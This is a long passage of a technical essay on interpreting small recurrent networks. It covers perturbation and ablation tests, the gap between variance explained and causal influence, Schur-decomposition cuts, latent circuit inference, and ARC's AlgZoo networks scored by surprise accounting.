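The standard account of the flip-flop predicts the third column. In a quiet interval between pulses, once the state has settled, a small push dies away, and it makes no difference when in the interval it comes. A push large enough to cross the boundary flips a bit, and the critical size is also the same throughout. (The formula misses such flips, because it holds only for small pushes when the network isn't linear.)

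If a network stores the bits in moving activity, the effect of a push should depend on when it happens. But if nearby states return to the same oscillation, a push away from its path dies out, much as it would near a stable fixed point. Only a push along the path lasts, by putting the network permanently ahead or behind. So small pushes in random directions could fail to show whether a network stores the bits in moving activity or at fixed points.

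A better test is to set the state back to what it was five steps earlier in the same quiet interval. At a stable fixed point this changes nothing, because the two states are identical. In an oscillating network it should delay all the later motion by five steps. Checking the outputs for errors after the reset would also show whether the bits depend on the timing of the oscillation or only on its shape.

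An even simpler test for the second alternative network is to place the state almost exactly on the fixed point near one of the eight outputs. The state should spiral away at a rate and frequency that can be calculated in advance from the eigenvalues at that point, whereas in an ordinary network it would stay there.

For a nonlinear network, one can calculate the true q for a given run by differentiating the output with respect to the earlier state, without understanding the network. An explanation should therefore get credit for how close it comes to the true q without this calculation, or for using one run to predict the effect of pushes in another, but not for reporting the calculated value, which is not a prediction.

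### Large activity and large influence

Researchers often score a simplified description of a network by variance explained, the share of the variation in activity that the description reproduces. The 2026 paper shows why this score can be a poor predictor of how the network responds to a push.

Qian and Pehlevan gave linear networks a number in a brief pulse and required them to output it after a fixed delay. Many networks can do this, so they searched for the one with the smallest combined penalty on large weights and large activity, and varied the balance between the two. When large weights were penalized more heavily, the best network had a single persistent direction, much like a line attractor. When large activity was penalized more heavily, the best networks resembled a chain, in which a faint signal passes from one direction of activity to the next and grows until the readout. In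 these chain-like networks, the directions with the most activity were not the ones that most affected the output.

A chain of two units is enough to see how this happens. Let both units leak at rate 1, let unit 2 drive unit 1 with strength 10, and let unit 1 be the output. To output 1 at time 2, the network has to start with 0.37 in unit 2 and nothing in unit 1. Halfway through the delay:

| | Activity | Share of variance | Change in the final output per unit of push |
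|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1.36 | 99% | 0.37 |
| Unit 2 | 0.14 | 1% | 3.7 |

A description that keeps only unit 1 explains 99% of the variance at this moment, but setting unit 2 to zero changes the final output from 1 to 0.5. The usual remedy, principal component analysis, finds the directions of greatest variance instead of single units, but it doesn't help here. One direction accounts for 99% of the variance over the whole run, yet if we keep only that direction when the number arrives, the network outputs about 1.5% of that number.

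Keeping activity low also makes a network more vulnerable to noise. In every linear network that does this task, multiplying each unit's activity for an input of 1 by its q and summing over the units gives 1 at every moment of the delay (in the chain, 1.36 × 0.37 + 0.14 × 3.7 = 1, up to rounding). So when the activity is small, q has to be large, and the noise in the output grows with q. Over the whole delay, E_x·E_q ≥ τ², where E_x is the squared activity summed over time, E_q is the same sum for q, and τ is the length of the delay. When the researchers also penalised this vulnerability, the faint directions became more active, and the number of directions with noticeable activity rose along with the number that the weights used.

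In this paper Qian and Pehlevan trained nonlinear networks to reproduce one summary signal from the motor cortex of mice that had to remember "left" or "right" during a delay. They then pushed the hidden state during the delay, either along the directions that separate left from right trials or along the remaining directions, and counted how often the answer flipped. The more the training penalised activity, the more often pushes along some of the remaining directions flipped the answer. Similarly, experiments on mice had found that low-variance directions had an outsized effect on behaviour.

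High variance explained is therefore weak evidence about causes unless someone also measures each direction's influence. One could weight each direction by its entry in q before adding up what a description captures, or run the network on the reduced state and look at the output.

### How far networks trained on one task resemble each other

If all networks trained on a task shared the same dynamics, a researcher could analyse one and predict how the others respond to a push. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, using 2,880 networks per task, with four designs, two activation functions, three sizes and 30 random seeds for each setting.

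For the flip-flop, they turned each network into a graph with arrows between fixed points. They nudged the state slightly off each fixed point 100 times and recorded where it went, which gave the probability for each arrow. The graphs were very similar across network designs, but the arrangement of the activity varied much more. They compared these arrangements with SVCCA, which keeps the directions that cover about 95% of the variance and looks for linear relations between two networks. On the running-total task, an untrained network could score as more similar to a trained one than two trained networks with different activation functions were to each other. This kind of score can evidently reflect a network's design more than what it has learned.

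The agreement between the graphs is somewhat weaker than it looks. The comparison requires networks with equal numbers of fixed points, so the researchers discarded the fewer than 10% that had an unusual number. Those networks are the most likely to respond differently to a push. The eigenvalues also differed. Simple recurrent networks kept the running total along one direction with an eigenvalue near 1, while LSTMs and GRUs spread it over many, so a push that fades in one network may persist in another.

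Solution degeneracy, in which training on one task leads to different internal solutions, depends heavily on the task. The networks that Turner and colleagues trained to compare or reproduce intervals fell into several types. Qian and Pehlevan cite *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) as further evidence that ordinary training can produce distinct solutions. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026) trained 20 networks to switch between four rhythms. Some switches brought in different units, some shifted the average activity so that the network oscillated at a different speed, and some changed the relative timing of units so that one rhythm cancelled out in the average. The mechanism used for a given pair of rhythms varied between training runs.

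Even for the flip-flop, the agreement among ordinary networks reflects both how people train them and what the task demands, since a small extra penalty during training was enough to produce networks without stable points. A researcher can reasonably expect a new flip-flop network to have eight stable points, but could easily check with a few pushes.

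## A copying network: removing parts defined by the dynamics

In a recurrent network, each neuron influences the others at every step. Silencing a single neuron, the obvious part to remove, therefore disturbs the network at every step of the run, and small losses compound. If the removal weakens a stored signal by 1% per step, only 28% of the signal is left after 128 steps.

A neuron can also take part in several computations. Suppose a network uses the sum of two neurons' activities for one task and their difference for another. Silencing either neuron damages both tasks, so the tasks seem to use the same mechanism. But if we remove the sum and keep the difference, which changes activities of (5, 3) to (1, −1), we damage only the first task.

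Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found this pattern in recurrent networks trained on 11 tasks. They looked for one cut that would harm only the task of responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and another that would harm only the task of picking the stronger of two stimuli. Their index is high if each cut harms only its own task. In networks with the tanh activation function, where neurons' activity can be positive or negative, cutting sets of neurons scored 0.00. They then trained a rotation of the state space so that a separate group of directions would suffice for each task. Removing those groups scored 0.37, or 0.47 if the directions didn't have to be perpendicular. In networks where neurons' activity can't be negative, cutting sets of neurons was enough to score 0.59.

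The rotated parts had an advantage because training had fitted them to the tasks. But a similar search for the best sets of neurons in the tanh networks reached only 0.08, so this fitting doesn't explain most of the difference.

### Separating rates from one-way couplings

Another option is to take the parts from the network's own recurrent weights, without fitting them to a task. Dräger (2026), in *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space*, does this with the Schur decomposition, which writes the weight matrix as

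W = QTQᵀ.

Q rotates (or reflects) the coordinate axes without stretching anything, and T is a simpler matrix that describes the same network along the new axes. Take two neurons with

W = [0.5, 0.4; −0.1, 1.0],

and ignore the activation function for now. Each neuron influences itself and the other, so the matrix is hard to read. Now describe the state by an amount s along the direction (1, 1) and an amount d along (−1, 1). One step of the network becomes

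new s = 0.9·s + 0.5·d
new d = 0.6·d,

so T = [0.9, 0.5; 0, 0.6]. The diagonal entries are the eigenvalues, which give the rate at which each amount would fade on its own. The 0.5 is a one-way coupling, through which d feeds s but s never feeds d. (In larger networks, a pair of complex eigenvalues appears as a two-by-two block on the diagonal, which describes a rotation.)

Removing the coupling leaves both eigenvalues unchanged, but it can change what the network does. If the intact network starts with s = 0 and d = 1, s rises to 0.88 after four steps and then fades. Without the coupling, s stays at 0. If the network starts with d = 0, the coupling adds nothing to s, so removing it makes no difference.

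In terms of neurons, this cut changes all four weights, giving [0.75, 0.15; 0.15, 0.75], so deleting connections one at a time would not find it.

Dräger's networks apply tanh at every step, so this picture is only approximate. With no input, the all-zero state is a fixed point, and W is the Jacobian there. The eigenvalues of W therefore describe the motion accurately near that state, but may not do so in the states the network passes through while copying.

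### Cutting the copying network

In the copy task, the network receives eight symbols, each a row of eight numbers that are either 1 or −1. The input then goes to zero, and the network has to keep reproducing the sequence from memory. Dräger measured the share of correct signs over the first 128 symbols generated, or 16 repetitions.

The main network had 72 neurons. Dräger ordered its Schur directions by the size of their eigenvalues and called a direction "leading" if its eigenvalue was at least 90% of the largest. There were 64 leading directions and eight others. The sequence also contains 8 × 8 = 64 bits, so the network may well store the sequence in the leading directions. Karuvally and colleagues describe a related network that repeats a sequence of binary vectors. Its activity was hard to interpret neuron by neuron, but rewriting its weights along directions that stand for stored items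 revealed the items and their interactions.

The split gives three groups of one-way couplings: those among the leading directions, those among the other eight, and those from the other eight into the leading ones. Dräger removed each group and every combination of groups without retraining the input or output weights.

| Couplings removed | Replay accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| Among the other eight | 1.00 |
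| Among the leading directions | 0.876 |
| Among the leading directions and among the other eight | 0.875 |
| From the other eight into the leading directions | 0.639 |
| From the other eight into the leading directions and among the other eight | 0.639 |
| From the other eight into the leading directions and among the leading directions | 0.624 |
| All three groups | 0.624 |

Guessing would score 0.5, so at an accuracy of 0.639 the network keeps only 28% of its advantage over guessing. The average also doesn't show how the memory fails. The network could score 0.639 by replaying about 36 symbols perfectly and then guessing, or by being equally unreliable from the first symbol to the last. A dynamical explanation should predict which of these happens.

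The group of couplings whose removal did no harm is also by far the smallest. Eight directions can have at most 28 one-way couplings among them, compared with 512 from those eight into the leading directions and nearly 2,000 among the leading directions. Removing so few couplings was therefore an easy test to pass. But group size can't explain all the differences in damage, because removing the 512 did much more damage than removing the nearly 2,000.

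All eight versions of the network in the table have exactly the same eigenvalues, because the cuts don't change the diagonal of T, but their accuracies range from 1.00 to 0.624. An explanation that lists only the eigenvalues of the weights is therefore incomplete for this network, however well the list matches a theory.

Dräger also trained a network under a constraint, based on the Cayley transform, that leaves almost no one-way couplings. This network replayed the sequence perfectly, and the same cuts had no effect because there were so few one-way couplings to remove. So the task doesn't require one-way couplings, even though one trained solution depends on them.

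### The same cuts on other tasks

Dräger made the same cuts in 64-neuron networks trained on the three-bit flip-flop, on producing sine waves of a requested frequency, and on adding up evidence from whichever input a cue selects. The error here is the fraction of the target's variance that the network fails to reproduce, so it is 0 for perfect output and 1 for a network that always outputs the average target. The table gives averages over three networks per task.

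| Task | Error of the intact network | Increase after cutting couplings into the leading directions | Increase after cutting couplings among the other directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-flop | 0.005 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Sine waves | 0.004 | 1.73 | 2.08 |
| Adding up evidence | 0.010 | 0.37 | 0.94 |

The group that could be removed from the copying network without harm was the most damaging one to remove in two of these three tasks. Removing it made the sine-wave networks perform about twice as badly as a constant output would. Removing the couplings among the leading directions had little effect on the flip-flop and sine-wave networks.

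The result can also depend on whether one adjusts for the size of a cut. For sine waves, dividing the extra error by the share of T that the cut removes makes the couplings into the leading directions the most important, with 21.1 against 12.3. The 90% threshold could matter too. In the copying network, thresholds of 85% and 95% gave the same split, but Dräger reports no such check for the other tasks.

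Dräger points out that removing a coupling may do no harm because the network wasn't using the directions removed. These tasks are simple enough that a network may visit only a small part of its state space, and removing a coupling outside that part has no effect, as in the two-neuron example when d = 0. The experiments can't distinguish this case from one where the network uses the coupling but can do without it. That would require measuring how much activity enters the removed directions and how strongly the output depends on them.

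An unused direction may also become important when the inputs change. In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, Hawes and Nolan (2026) trained a network to move along a track at varying speeds and stop in a reward zone. On half the trials no signal marked the zone, so the network had to work out its location from its speed. They split the network's weights into modes and ranked them by strength. Each mode responds to one pattern of activity and drives another.

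At the speeds used in training, the five strongest modes were enough to earn over 75% of the rewards. The other modes were not just noise, because earning over 99% took at least 224 modes and stopping accurately at unfamiliar speeds took more than 128.

Hawes and Nolan also found what the weaker modes do. When the speed changed for a single step, the two strongest modes briefly misrepresented the location. The full network corrected the error on the next step, but a network reduced to two modes didn't. This result is more informative than the reward score because it connects the removed modes to a particular movement of the state.

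### Lesions tied to shared motifs

A researcher can also choose which neurons to cut by their role in the dynamics. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained networks on 15 tasks that share subtasks, such as remembering a direction or responding in the opposite direction. They use "dynamical motif" to mean a pattern of motion around a set of fixed points that carries out one such subtask. For example, two tasks that require remembering a direction can use the same ring of fixed points.

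The researchers measured how much the activity of each neuron in a 128-neuron network varied with the stimulus in every period of every task. They grouped neurons with similar profiles, silenced a group for the whole trial, and searched for the fixed points again.

One group was active mainly when the network had to respond after a delay. During the delay, the ring that stores the direction lies in a part of the state space that doesn't affect the output. When the signal to respond arrives, the ring normally rotates so that the output can reflect the stored direction. With this group silenced, the ring barely rotated and the network failed the delayed-response tasks. The fixed points used while the stimulus was present hardly moved. Silencing another group disrupted tasks that require the opposite response but left the fixed points for the ordinary version of those tasks almost unchanged.

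These lesions connect the two kinds of explanation well. The ablation score identifies which tasks a group of neurons supports, and the altered fixed points explain why those tasks fail. But the paper shows only six example lesions, two of which combined neighbouring groups, and the boundaries between groups depend on a threshold that Driscoll and colleagues call arbitrary. Each lesion also lasted for the whole trial, so the experiments didn't test when the neurons matter. If the account is right, silencing the delayed-response group only before the signal to respond should do little harm.

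The method also depends on the activation function. In tanh networks, the researchers found similar clusters of task periods, but the clusters didn't correspond to individual neurons. This is consistent with the score of 0.00 that Saha and colleagues later got by cutting neurons in such networks.

Driscoll and colleagues also tested the motifs without removing anything. The task of remembering a direction and then responding in the opposite one combines two subtasks. They trained networks on two other tasks that together contain both subtasks, froze all the recurrent weights, and then trained only the input that specifies the task. The networks learned the new task about as well and as quickly as networks that had first trained on all 14 other tasks. Networks that had not practiced responding in the opposite direction learned much more slowly. The motifs evidently help predict which new tasks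 a network can learn quickly, which no ablation score would show.

### A small circuit inferred from activity

If single neurons are the wrong parts, it may still be possible to find a circuit whose nodes are patterns of activity across many neurons. In *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, Langdon and Engel fit such a circuit to a larger network's activity and output together. If y is the activity of the large network and x the activity of the small circuit, the model is

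y = Qx and dx/dt = −x + max(0, w·x + v·u),

where u is the input, and w and v are the circuit's recurrent and input weights. Each column of Q is the pattern of activity in the large network that stands for one node.

They tried this on a network of 50 neurons whose task is to classify either the colour or the motion of moving dots, depending on a cue. The fitted circuit had eight nodes: two for the cue, two for colour, two for motion and two for the choice. It reproduced 96% of the variance in the large network's activity. In this circuit, the cue for motion inhibits the colour nodes, and the cue for colour inhibits the motion nodes, so the irrelevant feature has little influence on the choice.

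If the small circuit is present in the large network, QᵀWQ should approximately equal w, where W is the large network's weight matrix. The correlation between the two was 0.89. This is good evidence, because the fitting procedure never used W.

The same relation turns a change to one connection in the circuit into a change to the large network. Weakening the connection from node j to node i means subtracting a multiple of q_i·q_jᵀ from W, where q_i and q_j are columns of Q. This can alter all 2,500 weights. When the researchers weakened the inhibition from the motion cue to the colour nodes, colour started to influence the network's judgements of motion, as the circuit predicted. Weakening the connection from the red node to the "right" choice made the network choose "right" less often when judging colour, also as predicted.

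The paper presents both results as matching shifts in the pattern of choices but gives no number for how closely the sizes of the shifts agreed. The results still support Langdon and Engel's argument that one needs the circuit to predict how changing the connections alters the flow.

They also show that a readable direction can be a poor choice of part. They trained a linear decoder to read the motion signal, and motion could still be read along the decoder's direction even when the task was to judge colour. Pushing the state along that direction had little effect on the network's choices, while an equally large push along the circuit's motion direction clearly shifted them.

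The method suits this network partly because its activity is simple, with eight directions covering 97.9% of the variance. In recordings from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys doing the same task, the fitted circuit's directions covered only 11% and 7% of the variance. The researchers also chose the eight nodes to match the task's inputs and outputs, so a network that uses an intermediate quantity would need extra nodes that nobody has specified in advance.

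### Scoring a dynamical explanation by ablation

We can score a dynamical explanation by ablation if it identifies which directions or couplings matter and implies that the network can do without the rest. A simple case is the two-unit memory described at the start, where the difference between the two activities is supposed to hold the memory and their sum is supposed to be irrelevant. If we hold the sum at its resting value, the memory behaves exactly as before, so the explanation gets a perfect score.

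But the score would also be perfect if the inhibition were 0.99 instead of 1, although the difference would then slowly decay. It would decay at the same rate in the ablated and intact networks, so comparing them doesn't show whether the account has the rate right. Performance kept after ablation therefore measures whether the account has found the directions the network needs, on the inputs tested and with the original output weights. Testing the account's claims about the motion requires predicting what the altered network will do, as with the uncorrected location error and the intruding colour.

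The score also depends on how we define the parts. Listing the eigenvalue 0.6 before 0.9 changes the Schur decomposition of the two-neuron example. The one-way coupling still has strength 0.5, but it connects different directions, and removing it gives [0.62, −0.07; −0.07, 0.88] instead of [0.75, 0.15; 0.15, 0.75]. Dräger's ordering by eigenvalue size is a reasonable convention, but a network doesn't have to organise its computation that way. Someone who tries several sets of parts and reports the one with the cleanest result has fitted the explanation to the test, so the parts need to be fixed in advance or scored on new inputs.

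## Finding the second-largest number: counting the bits an explanation leaves unexplained

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, wants an explanation of a trained network to imply how often the network is right. In January 2026 it released *AlgZoo*, a set of tiny recurrent networks and transformers on which anyone can try this. Each network has between 8 and 1,408 parameters and was trained on a simple algorithmic task. ARC has spent by far the most time on recurrent networks that read a list of numbers and report the position of the second-largest.

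Such a network has d hidden neurons and reads n numbers, one per step. Its hidden state h starts at zero, and each number x changes it by the rule

new h = max(0, W·h + u·x),

where u holds the input weights and W the recurrent weights. After the last number, an output matrix V turns h into n scores, one per position, and the highest score is the answer. That makes d + d² + nd parameters, which is 10 for two neurons and two numbers, 32 for four neurons and three numbers, and 432 for 16 neurons and ten numbers.

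### Two neurons, two numbers

With two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller. ARC built a two-neuron network by hand that always finds it:

u = [1; −1], W = [−1, 1; 1, −1], V = [1, −1; −1, 1].

| | Input (3, 1) | Input (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| State after the first number | max(0, (3, −3)) = (3, 0) | max(0, (1, −1)) = (1, 0) |
| Recurrent weights times that state | (−3, 3) | (−1, 1) |
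| Input weights times the second number | (1, −1) | (3, −3) |
| State after the second number | max(0, (−2, 2)) = (0, 2) | max(0, (2, −2)) = (2, 0) |
| Scores | (−2, 2) | (2, −2) |
| Answer | second position, which holds 1 | first position, which holds 1 |

In the circuit explanation, the two neurons receive the input with opposite signs, and each suppresses itself and excites the other. In the dynamical explanation, only the difference D between their activities matters, and each step replaces D with x − D, where x is the current input number. After two numbers, D is the second minus the first, and its sign gives the answer.

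The trained 10-parameter network has weights with the same signs but less tidy values. It makes a mistake on about one pair in 13,000 when the numbers come from a standard normal distribution.

### An accuracy estimate deduced from the weights

ARC's view is that explaining a network's performance means estimating that performance by deduction from the network's structure. It calls the result a mechanistic estimate, as opposed to one that runs the network on random inputs and assumes the rest are similar. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example. Suppose a rough argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, but on 100 of its 2^n possible inputs it outputs 1 every time. Someone relying on sampling would conclude that the average is about 1. A mechanistic estimator should answer 100/2^n, because it has no structural reason yet to think that the other inputs behave the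 same way. (ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", as one of its researchers at ARC readily admits.)

A mechanistic estimate can be very crude. For a network that chooses among ten positions, one could estimate its accuracy as 10% without looking at its weights. ARC therefore scores these estimates, using measures that include squared error for a given amount of computation, and compares them with random sampling. If a network's accuracy is p, testing it on N random lists gives an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/N. The 432-parameter network is right 95.3% of the time, so 1,000 lists give a typical error of about 0.7 percentage points, and 100,000 lists give about 0.07. To compete, a mechanistic estimate has to be at least as accurate as sampling without using more computation. ARC conjectures that this is always possible given suitable advice about the network's structure.

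The advice could contain the answer. To prevent this, ARC proposes adding enough random noise to the AlgZoo networks' weights to change their accuracy substantially, then averaging the estimate's squared error over many noisy copies. Memorising the figure of 95.3% then doesn't help. The estimate must correctly predict how accuracy changes with the weights, so this score is partly a perturbation test.

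ARC's other score is surprise accounting, which ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* introduced in 2024:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The surprise of the explanation counts the facts about the network that had to turn out a certain way for the explanation to work. A fact that had an even chance of being otherwise costs 1 bit. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the behaviour still seems once we accept those facts. (These two parts resemble the length of a proof and the tightness of the bound it proves, but both are in bits.)

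ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, which outputs TRUE in all 256 cases.

| What the explanation points out | Bits for the explanation | Bits still unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which is TRUE three times in four on random inputs | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
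| Also, each AND in one half faces an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Together, the three facts show that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, so their OR must be TRUE. Knowing the pattern of NOT gates improves the total by less than a tenth of a bit on its own, yet the final explanation depends on it. Partial understanding can therefore barely improve this score until the explanation is complete.

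This measure differs slightly from ordinary description length. The shortest description of the circuit's 256 outputs is "always TRUE", but that doesn't explain why this arrangement of gates produces them.

ARC says we fully understand a network when the total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. ARC made one half of the example circuit at random and negated it to get the other, so it knew there was no further pattern unless one had arisen by accident.

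### Forty bits for ten parameters

To explain the trained 10-parameter network, ARC first rescaled its neurons so that the input weights became 1 and −1. This gives an equivalent network whatever the weights are, so it adds no bits. With the recurrent weights written as [−p, q; r, −s], ARC then checked that all ten signs match those of the hand-built network, that p and s are at most 1, and that q and r are at least 1. The ten signs and four size limits add up to 14 bits.

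If the two numbers are x and y, the second position's score minus the first's is αx − βy, where α and β are positive and depend on which neurons are active. They take different values in six wedge-shaped regions of the plane, four of which lie entirely on one side of the diagonal x = y. In those four, the network's answer is correct as long as the right one of α and β is larger, and checking this takes 4 bits.

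The diagonal runs through the other two wedges, where both neurons are active at the second step. The network is correct on both sides of the diagonal only if α and β are equal. They are equal to within about one part in 2^11, which takes 11 bits per wedge to specify.

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of the ten parameters | 10 |
| Whether each recurrent weight is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
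| Which coefficient is larger, in four wedges | 4 |
| Near-equality of the coefficients, in two wedges | 22 |
| Surprise left once we accept the explanation | about 0 |
| Total | about 40 |

The leftover surprise is close to zero because the error rate can be calculated from geometry. A mismatch of one part in 2^11 tilts the network's boundary away from the diagonal by about 2^−12 radians in each of the two wedges. The normal distribution is the same in every direction, so the fraction of wrong answers is 2^−11/2π, or about 1 in 13,000, which is close to the measured rate. This calculation took a handful of operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

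ARC considers this a full understanding because training probably had to tune those coefficients until they were nearly equal, so the optimisation plausibly supplied 40 bits. Nobody has measured how many bits it supplied. Storing the weights at 32 bits each takes 320 bits, which is a loose upper limit.

The total of 40 bits is also somewhat debatable. In one of the four easy wedges, the difference in scores is proportional to r·x − y, so finding that α is at least as large as β repeats the finding that r is at least 1. The same is true of the other three, so ARC seems to have counted the same 4 bits twice. Listing the neurons in the opposite order gives the same network, which arguably removes another bit. And the count of 11 bits per wedge assumes that α/β could easily have been far from 1. Someone who already expected it to be within 10% of 1 would count about 8 bits. With all three adjustments,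 the total is about 28. The difference hardly matters for this network, but it would matter if two rival explanations were ten bits apart.

The 32-parameter network is right 98.5% of the time. It is already deep enough that ARC wouldn't accept a check of every region as an adequate explanation. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so for much deeper networks, listing them would take far more bits than the weights do. ARC instead used approximate symmetries to treat many regions together. The resulting estimates roughly match those from sampling, and ARC thinks it more or less fully understands the network, though it is less sure than in the two-neuron case. The analysis also led to a hand-built version that is right 99.99% of the time.

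### Five neurons out of sixteen

In the 432-parameter network, ARC looked for neurons with a recognisable job and found a pair, neurons 2 and 4, that listen to almost no others. After rescaling, their weights are approximately

new n2 = max(0, n2 + n4)
new n4 = max(0, x − n2 − n4).

Neuron 2 therefore holds the largest number seen up to the previous step (or 0, if all were negative), and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. Their sum is the running maximum. Neurons 6 and 7 compare this pair with the latest number:

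new n6 = max(0, n2 − x)
new n7 = max(0, n2 + n4 − x).

Here is what happens when the list starts 4, 5, 3:

| Number read | n2 | n4 | n2 + n4 | n6 | n7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

If we add the latest number, 3, back to neuron 7, we get 5, the maximum so far. Adding it to neuron 6 gives 4, the maximum with the 5 left out. Neuron 1 does the same but leaves out the number before that. These "leave-one-out" maxima are useful because the maximum drops only when the largest number is left out, and it drops to the second-largest.

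ARC extended the idea into a hand-built network that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and reaches 99% accuracy, but it needs 22 neurons and the trained network has only 16. Most of the trained neurons have no known counterpart in the hand-built network, and the 11 that ARC hasn't decoded mostly have dense connections. The weights of the decoded neurons are only approximately 0, 1 or −1, and the approximation errors grow as the neurons get more complex.

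If we took the hand-built network as the explanation and used its accuracy to estimate the trained network's, we would be off by 3.7 percentage points. Running the trained network on about 33 random lists would give an equally good estimate. ARC says matching sampling on this network would be a major research breakthrough, and fully understanding the network would be harder still.

### Charging for connections and for motion

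ARC describes neurons 2 and 4 by their connections and by what they compute over time. The second description is dynamical. If S is their sum, each step replaces S with the larger of S and the input x. When x is zero, every state (S, 0) with S above zero is a fixed point and the eigenvalue along this line is 1, so the pair is a line attractor like the two-unit memory.

Surprise accounting counts the bits needed to establish the facts about the weights behind an explanation, however short the explanation is. Deriving "S becomes the larger of S and x" requires checking six weights and confirming that 28 connections from other neurons are close to zero. At a nominal 4 bits per weight, the six weights take 24 bits and the near-zero connections take 112, so most of the total goes to showing that nothing else interferes.

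A dynamical claim takes fewer bits to state when it constrains only a combination of weights. In the 10-parameter network, α/β is a weighted average of p and r in one of the two crucial wedges, and of q and s in the other. If p falls short of 1, r can make up for it. ARC uses 22 bits to specify these two averages, while specifying all eight weights that rescaling leaves free to 11 bits each would take 88. Together, the averages mean that the first number still counts for as much as the second after passing through the recurrent weights once. That is a claim about what the state retains, so more than half of the 40 bits specify something dynamical, although ARC doesn't divide its count this way.

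But a dynamical explanation doesn't count as a mechanistic estimate if it comes only from watching the network run. Ságodi and colleagues located slow manifolds by running their networks for thousands of steps, so those manifolds wouldn't count until someone derived them from the weights.

### Replies and later work

Two readers of ARC's post soon tried to explain the 432-parameter network. One found that the activity of neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 approximately follows a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest arrived. The fit has an R² of 0.992, though it is closer to 0.95 for some subsets. This reader could only partly explain how the connections produce this sum, and didn't know how the network tracks positions.

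The other reader, Keane, found that almost every ablation hurts accuracy badly, so an account of five neurons must be leaving out a lot. Setting all the inputs except the two largest to zero raised accuracy to 100%, which suggests that the mistakes come from interference by the other eight numbers. In Keane's dynamical explanation of how the network outputs a position, the hidden state moves along a spiral, and the output weights convert its angle into a position. A smaller offset, about a quarter of the size, indicates whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest.

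A commenter asked whether Keane could turn this into an estimate of accuracy, with the correlations deduced from the weights. Keane then worked out which neurons are active at each step. Once we know that, the network is linear, and the remaining steps multiply into a single matrix. The magnitude of its largest eigenvalue is between 0.76 and 1.05 if the largest number came first, and between 1.37 and 2.91 if it came second. This is progress towards a derivation, but it describes lists with only two non-zero numbers, where the network makes no mistakes, and can't yet account for the 4.7% of ordinary lists that the network gets wrong.

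It might also require many bits. The two largest numbers can occupy 90 different arrangements of positions, and each arrangement has its own matrix. If we had to check whether each of 16 neurons was active at each of ten steps for every arrangement, we would need 14,400 bits, slightly more than the 13,824 that store the weights at 32 bits each. Keane reports that the patterns of active neurons are quite stable after a large input, so the actual number should be lower, but nobody has calculated it.

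By late September 2026, ARC's list of posts included no follow-up on these networks, though an outside interpretability library, *candle-mi 0.1.8*, had added support for them. ARC has concentrated on feed-forward networks with random weights. It reports an algorithm that estimates their average output more efficiently than sampling, and has launched a public contest to improve on it. ARC thinks recurrent networks are likely to be much harder, even with random weights, because they reuse the same weights at every step, which lets interesting structure arise by chance. The ARC researcher quoted earlier writes that they don't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of turning a network's structure into advice for an estimator.

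### Accuracy as a narrow target

An explanation can predict the network's accuracy on normally distributed lists almost correctly while missing a whole kind of behaviour. When at least nine of the ten numbers are negative, the second-largest is negative too, and the running maximum in neurons 2 and 4 helps little because it never goes below zero. This happens in 11 of every 1,024 random lists. An explanation that doesn't cover these lists would misjudge the network's overall accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points, but it could be useless on lists of mostly negative numbers.

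The analysis of the 10-parameter network predicts more than the network's accuracy. It locates the mistakes in two thin slivers beside the diagonal, so it predicts that the network will do much worse on nearly equal pairs. None of these networks adds a constant to its inputs, so multiplying every number in a list by 100 won't change the answer. You couldn't predict either from the error rate alone. Evaluators could give credit for such predictions by requiring estimates for several input distributions, chosen after the explanation is fixed.

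ARC itself wants to compete with sampling so that it can estimate the probability of rare, catastrophic failures. If a failure requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, sampling would need about 10^18 runs to find it. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate their probabilities separately with about three million runs in total. People don't need to be able to read the explanation for this purpose. ARC expects that it could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person, so a good score on either of ARC's measures wouldn't mean that anyone had understood the network in the everyday sense.

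## Networks that multiply group elements: ranking rival explanations by proof length

A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the permutations of a few objects. Multiplying two of them means doing one and then the other, and the order can matter. In the digit notation from the permutation-tracking transformers, each digit gives the new position of the corresponding object. With three objects, 132 swaps the last two and 213 swaps the first two. Doing 132 and then 213 gives 231, but the reverse order gives 312.

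Several researchers have trained small networks to multiply in this way. Such a network isn't a sequence model itself, because it receives both elements, x and y, at once. It does a single step of the task that the transformers did 100 times in a row. It has one hidden layer, and each hidden neuron has the activity

max(0, l(x) + r(y)),

where l and r are learned lists with one number per group element. The neuron then adds its activity, multiplied by u(z), to the score of each possible answer z. To explain the network, one has to explain what these three lists contain and how the neurons combine. With five objects, each list has 120 entries and there are 14,400 pairs to multiply.

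### Matrices or cosets

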